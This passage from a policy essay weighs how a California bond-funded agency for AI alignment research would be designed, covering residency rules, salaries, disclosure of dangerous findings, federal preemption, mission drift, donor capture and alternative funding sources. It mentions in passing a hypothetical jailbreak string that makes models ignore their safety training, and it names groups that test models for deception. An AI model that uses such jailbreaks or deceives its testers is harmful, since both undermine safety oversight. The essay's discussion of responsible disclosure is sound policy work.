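State taxpayers repay the bond, so sponsors usually promise that the money will stay in the state. The text of Proposition 38, published by the California Secretary of State, limits grants to universities and research institutions based in California.

Such a rule would be less limiting in California than in any other state. Perhaps 200 of the 530 people in the 2025 count work there, judging by where their organizations are based. Even so, 89 researchers would be almost half of that group. The rule would also exclude strong teams in London and elsewhere, so a good proposal from Apollo Research, a London nonprofit that tests models for deception, might lose to a mediocre one from Los Angeles. A state with few alignment groups would have little competition for its grants.

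A reasonable compromise would require a California institution to lead each project but let it pass up to a quarter of the grant to partners elsewhere. In the example, at most $20 million a year would leave the state. Opponents would criticize this spending in their advertisements, although safety methods that work in California also work elsewhere.

#### Competing with company pay

Federal visa filings list salaries of $245,000 to $685,000 for OpenAI's research scientists, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make*. The $190,000 salary in the example is below that range, and stock makes the gap far wider. OpenAI's stock compensation averaged $1.5 million per worker in 2025, according to Futurism's *Well Stocked*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

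If the agency matched the middle of the salary range, with benefits and overhead in the same proportion, it could support about 60 researchers instead of 89. Paying each researcher another $1.5 million in place of the stock would cut the number to 28. The agency would have to attract people who care about independence, the freedom to publish or the problem itself. Nonprofits already employ many such people, but a measure shouldn't depend on an unlimited supply of them.

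State pay scales matter more for the agency's own staff than for its grantees, because a program manager might be a state employee, while a nonprofit can pay whatever its grant terms allow. Proposition 71 let CIRM's board set staff salaries by comparison with those at university medical schools and research institutes. An alignment measure would need a similar clause that named different employers for comparison, or the agency would struggle to hire anyone able to question a company's technical claims.

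#### Publishing dangerous findings

State agencies normally have to meet in public and release their records on request. These rules help outsiders notice favoritism, but they could also spread a dangerous finding. Suppose a grantee discovers a short piece of text that makes several popular models ignore their safety training. If the grantee describes it in a progress report, anyone might be able to get the report before the models' developers have fixed the problem.

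Proposition 71 let CIRM's board meet in private to discuss confidential inventions and unpublished research. That exemption mainly protects information because it is valuable, and an alignment agency would need an exemption for harmful information. Proposition 38's blanket exemption for its chosen institute goes much too far.

A narrower clause could let the agency withhold only the details that would help someone cause serious harm. A security officer would decide what to withhold, and the developer would have no veto. The agency would announce within 30 days that a finding exists, and the secrecy would end after a year unless the officer renewed it in writing. A developer could still argue that every embarrassing failure was too dangerous to publish, so an outside auditor should review the officer's decisions.

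Delaying disclosure of a flaw helps most when the model is closed, because the company can fix it for everyone at once. Nobody can fix every downloaded copy of an open-weight model, so a grantee who finds a flaw in one may have to choose between warning its users and keeping the flaw from attackers.

#### Federal attempts to override state law

The bill that Obernolte and Trahan drafted in June probably wouldn't affect state research grants. The override in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) covers state laws "regulating artificial intelligence model development," and paying professors to study models doesn't regulate how anyone develops them. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that the override would last three years. If Congress passed the bill in 2027, the override could expire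 around the time an agency approved in 2028 began to spend heavily.

The risk would be greater if the same measure required developers to give grantees access to their models. That requirement would regulate companies, so a federal override could apply to it. Drafters could put the access rule in a separate law, or at least state that the grants continue if a court strikes the rule down.

A state also can't avoid the problem just by using its spending power. In 1986 the US Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin rule against buying from companies that repeatedly broke federal labor law, reasoning that the rule was a form of regulation. A clause that let state offices buy AI only from developers who cooperated with the agency's grantees could face the same objection.

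The federal government can put pressure on researchers more directly. Daily Bruin (2026) reported that the Trump administration had frozen more than $584 million of UCLA's research funding, almost six times the example agency's yearly budget. That dispute wasn't about AI safety, but a university that depends on federal grants might hesitate to host a laboratory whose findings embarrassed the White House, even if the state paid for all of its work. Independent nonprofits with no federal money would be less exposed to this pressure, which is a good reason to let them apply.

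### Three cases to plan for

Sponsors can decide in advance how an agency would handle a few likely problems. Each rule below would have to be in the ballot measure's text before the vote, because people who want to bend it would have much more influence afterwards.

#### AI advances faster than the bond schedule

Suppose voters approve the measure in 2028, but opponents' lawsuits delay bond sales until AI agents are doing most alignment research. The planned grants for three-year projects by human researchers would then make little sense.

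The measure would need to fund the agency before the bonds sell. Proposition 38 provides a loan of up to $100 million from the General Fund to its chosen institute. The state expects to recover the loan from the bond money, within 12 months if possible. A loan that size would pay for the example agency's entire first year. But if a court later voided the bonds, taxpayers might not get the money back. Legislators would also have to find $100 million in the ordinary budget, which the bond was supposed to avoid.

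The measure should also let the agency speed up or stop. The board could spend several years' money at once, by a two-thirds vote, if researchers had an urgent use for it. It could also stop making new grants if an outside review found that they no longer helped. If the agency stopped after three years, the state would have borrowed about $300 million, and its peak repayments would be about $22 million a year instead of $74 million.

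An agency that can stop early gives up some of the security that makes bond funding attractive. A doctoral student won't join a laboratory whose grant might disappear next year, so the agency would have to honor grants it had already made. The power to speed up spending is also risky, because the board could spend most of the money during a scare and have little left when researchers understood the problem better.

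#### The mission drifts

Sponsors like to promise jobs, which appeal to legislators. Proposition 38's stated purposes include high-paying jobs, "biomedical industrial projects" and world leadership for California's life sciences industries. An alignment agency with similar purposes could justify a grant to a local startup that makes AI customer service agents more reliable, because the startup would create jobs and could describe its work as alignment.

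This kind of drift is hard to notice from one year to the next. If the diverted share of the budget started at zero and grew by 5 percentage points each year, it would reach 45 percent by the tenth year. Over those ten years, $225 million would have gone to purposes voters had not approved.

The measure could prevent this by limiting the agency to helping people detect, understand and prevent AI behavior that designers and users don't intend. It would bar reviewers from counting jobs or economic growth in favor of a grant. Reviewers would have to explain in writing why a company wouldn't fund the work itself, and an auditor would check a sample of those explanations every year.

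However, a strict rule would exclude some good research. Training models on human feedback began partly as safety research, but it also made chatbots much more useful to customers. A reviewer applying the rule in 2017 might have rejected it because companies had an obvious reason to pay for it. The agency could set aside a tenth of its grants for work with large commercial benefits, provided reviewers thought the safety benefit justified the grant.

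The definition of alignment will also change, so the legislature should be able to update it by a two-thirds vote, but not to add economic purposes. This would still prevent a future legislature from broadening the agency's work for good reasons, such as a new AI risk unrelated to unintended behavior. Sponsors would have to accept that limit and campaign without promising jobs.

#### A sponsor drafts the measure for its own institute

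California's constitution already forbids ballot measures that name or identify a private corporation to perform a function. Proposition 38 instead lists criteria that direct half its money to a single institute. An earlier measure, Proposition 34, also targeted one organization without naming it. Voters narrowly approved it in 2024, and according to Piedmont Exedra, it seemed to restrict only the AIDS Healthcare Foundation.

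Disclosing who paid for the petition doesn't solve this. An official sheet from the California Secretary of State (2026) named the major funders of Proposition 38's petition, but the state's summary on that sheet didn't mention the funders' connection to the institute.

An alignment measure should therefore limit what any organization can receive:

- No recipient gets more than 10 percent of the grant money, and no share is reserved for an institution that fits a list of criteria.
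- Applicants don't have to have met any condition before the sponsor filed the measure.
- An organization that a major campaign donor founded or chairs can't receive a grant for five years.

Under the 10 percent limit, the agency couldn't pay for a large institute with its own computing cluster, even if the field turned out to need one. The limit allows $8 million a year, enough for only about nine researchers at $900,000 each. A 20 percent limit would allow about 18 researchers but leave more room for favoritism.

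If the rule on donors covered every organization that a donor mainly funds, a campaign paid for by Dustin Moskovitz could make much of the field ineligible. The narrower version covers only organizations that a donor founded or runs, and the agency would disclose other connections.

The obvious weakness of these limits is that a sponsor who wants the money for its own institute won't write them. Universities and scientists could refuse to endorse a measure that lacks the limits, but Proposition 38 passed despite public criticism from scientists. Lawmakers who write the bond themselves can insist on the limits, which is one of the better reasons to accept the slower legislative route.

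### Other ways to fund the same work

The realistic alternatives are a yearly appropriation, a national body and a philanthropic fund. Any of them could pay for the same 89 researchers.

| Source of money | Earliest likely start | Who could apply | Main threat to independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State bond | Late 2028 or 2029 | Mostly in-state groups | The sponsor, the governor and companies that control access |
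| Yearly state appropriation | July 2027 | Mostly in-state groups | Legislators, every year |
| National body | Whenever Congress provides money | Groups across the country | The White House |
| Philanthropic fund | Within months | Groups anywhere | Donors' ties to AI companies |

#### A yearly appropriation

California could easily pay for an agency this size without borrowing. Its General Fund takes in roughly $200 billion a year, and $100 million is about 0.05 percent of that. Borrowing would reduce the state's largest yearly bill from $100 million to only about $74 million, and would cost taxpayers about $470 million in interest. A bond makes more sense for a sum like CIRM's $5.5 billion, which legislators would struggle to find in the budget.

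Legislators could also change an appropriation as quickly as the field changes. If AI agents took over most alignment research in 2028, legislators could move money from salaries to computing in the next budget without needing a court to interpret a ballot measure.

Legislators could make the program harder to end by setting aside several years' money at once, for example $200 million in 2027 to spend over four years. A later legislature could still take back whatever the agency hadn't spent. Paying grantees in advance would protect the money better, but the agency would have less control over how they spent it.

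#### A national body

AI risk crosses state borders, and a national body wouldn't have to restrict grants by where researchers live. It could hold classified information, and Congress could give it access to companies' models with no risk of a federal override. The British government's Alignment Project has shown that a national program can choose grantees quickly.

The June House draft shows what an American version might do. Licensed independent organizations would audit frontier developers. The federal AI testing center would analyze the auditors' reports, which could give it evidence about companies' safety practices that a state could not obtain through grants. The draft also lists federal "grand challenges" in AI, which could include alignment problems.

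But the center's proposed duties mix safety with promotion. It would measure and reduce national security risks, but also preserve American leadership in AI and speed up adoption. The draft therefore already contains the mission drift that a state measure would have to guard against. For some of its other work, the center would rely on public or voluntarily provided information, so companies could still decide what to show it. An administration that dislikes the center's findings could also keep them private. A state agency would be useful mainly as a second public source of evidence, overseen by different politicians.

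#### A philanthropic fund

A private fund could start this winter, support a team in any country and pay enough to compete with companies. It would not need a campaign, and nobody could delay it by challenging an election. Coefficient's expected giving for 2026 alone would cover all ten years.

A well-designed fund could also be more independent than most private funding is now. Suppose donors gave $1 billion irrevocably to a new foundation, which sold any AI company shares and chose a board with no ties to the donors or the companies. If its investments earned 4 percent a year, it could spend $100 million a year for 13 years, three years longer than the bond-funded agency, at no cost to taxpayers. The donors couldn't withdraw the money if they disliked a finding, and a crash in AI shares wouldn't shrink the fund much more than it would shrink any other investment.

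Voters would have no say in a donor-funded foundation, and it would have no duty to publish its decisions or hold its meetings in public. Its first board would probably come from the same small network as the donors, so it might share their views about which research matters. A state agency could fund people whom that network overlooks, but only if its reviewers came from outside the network.
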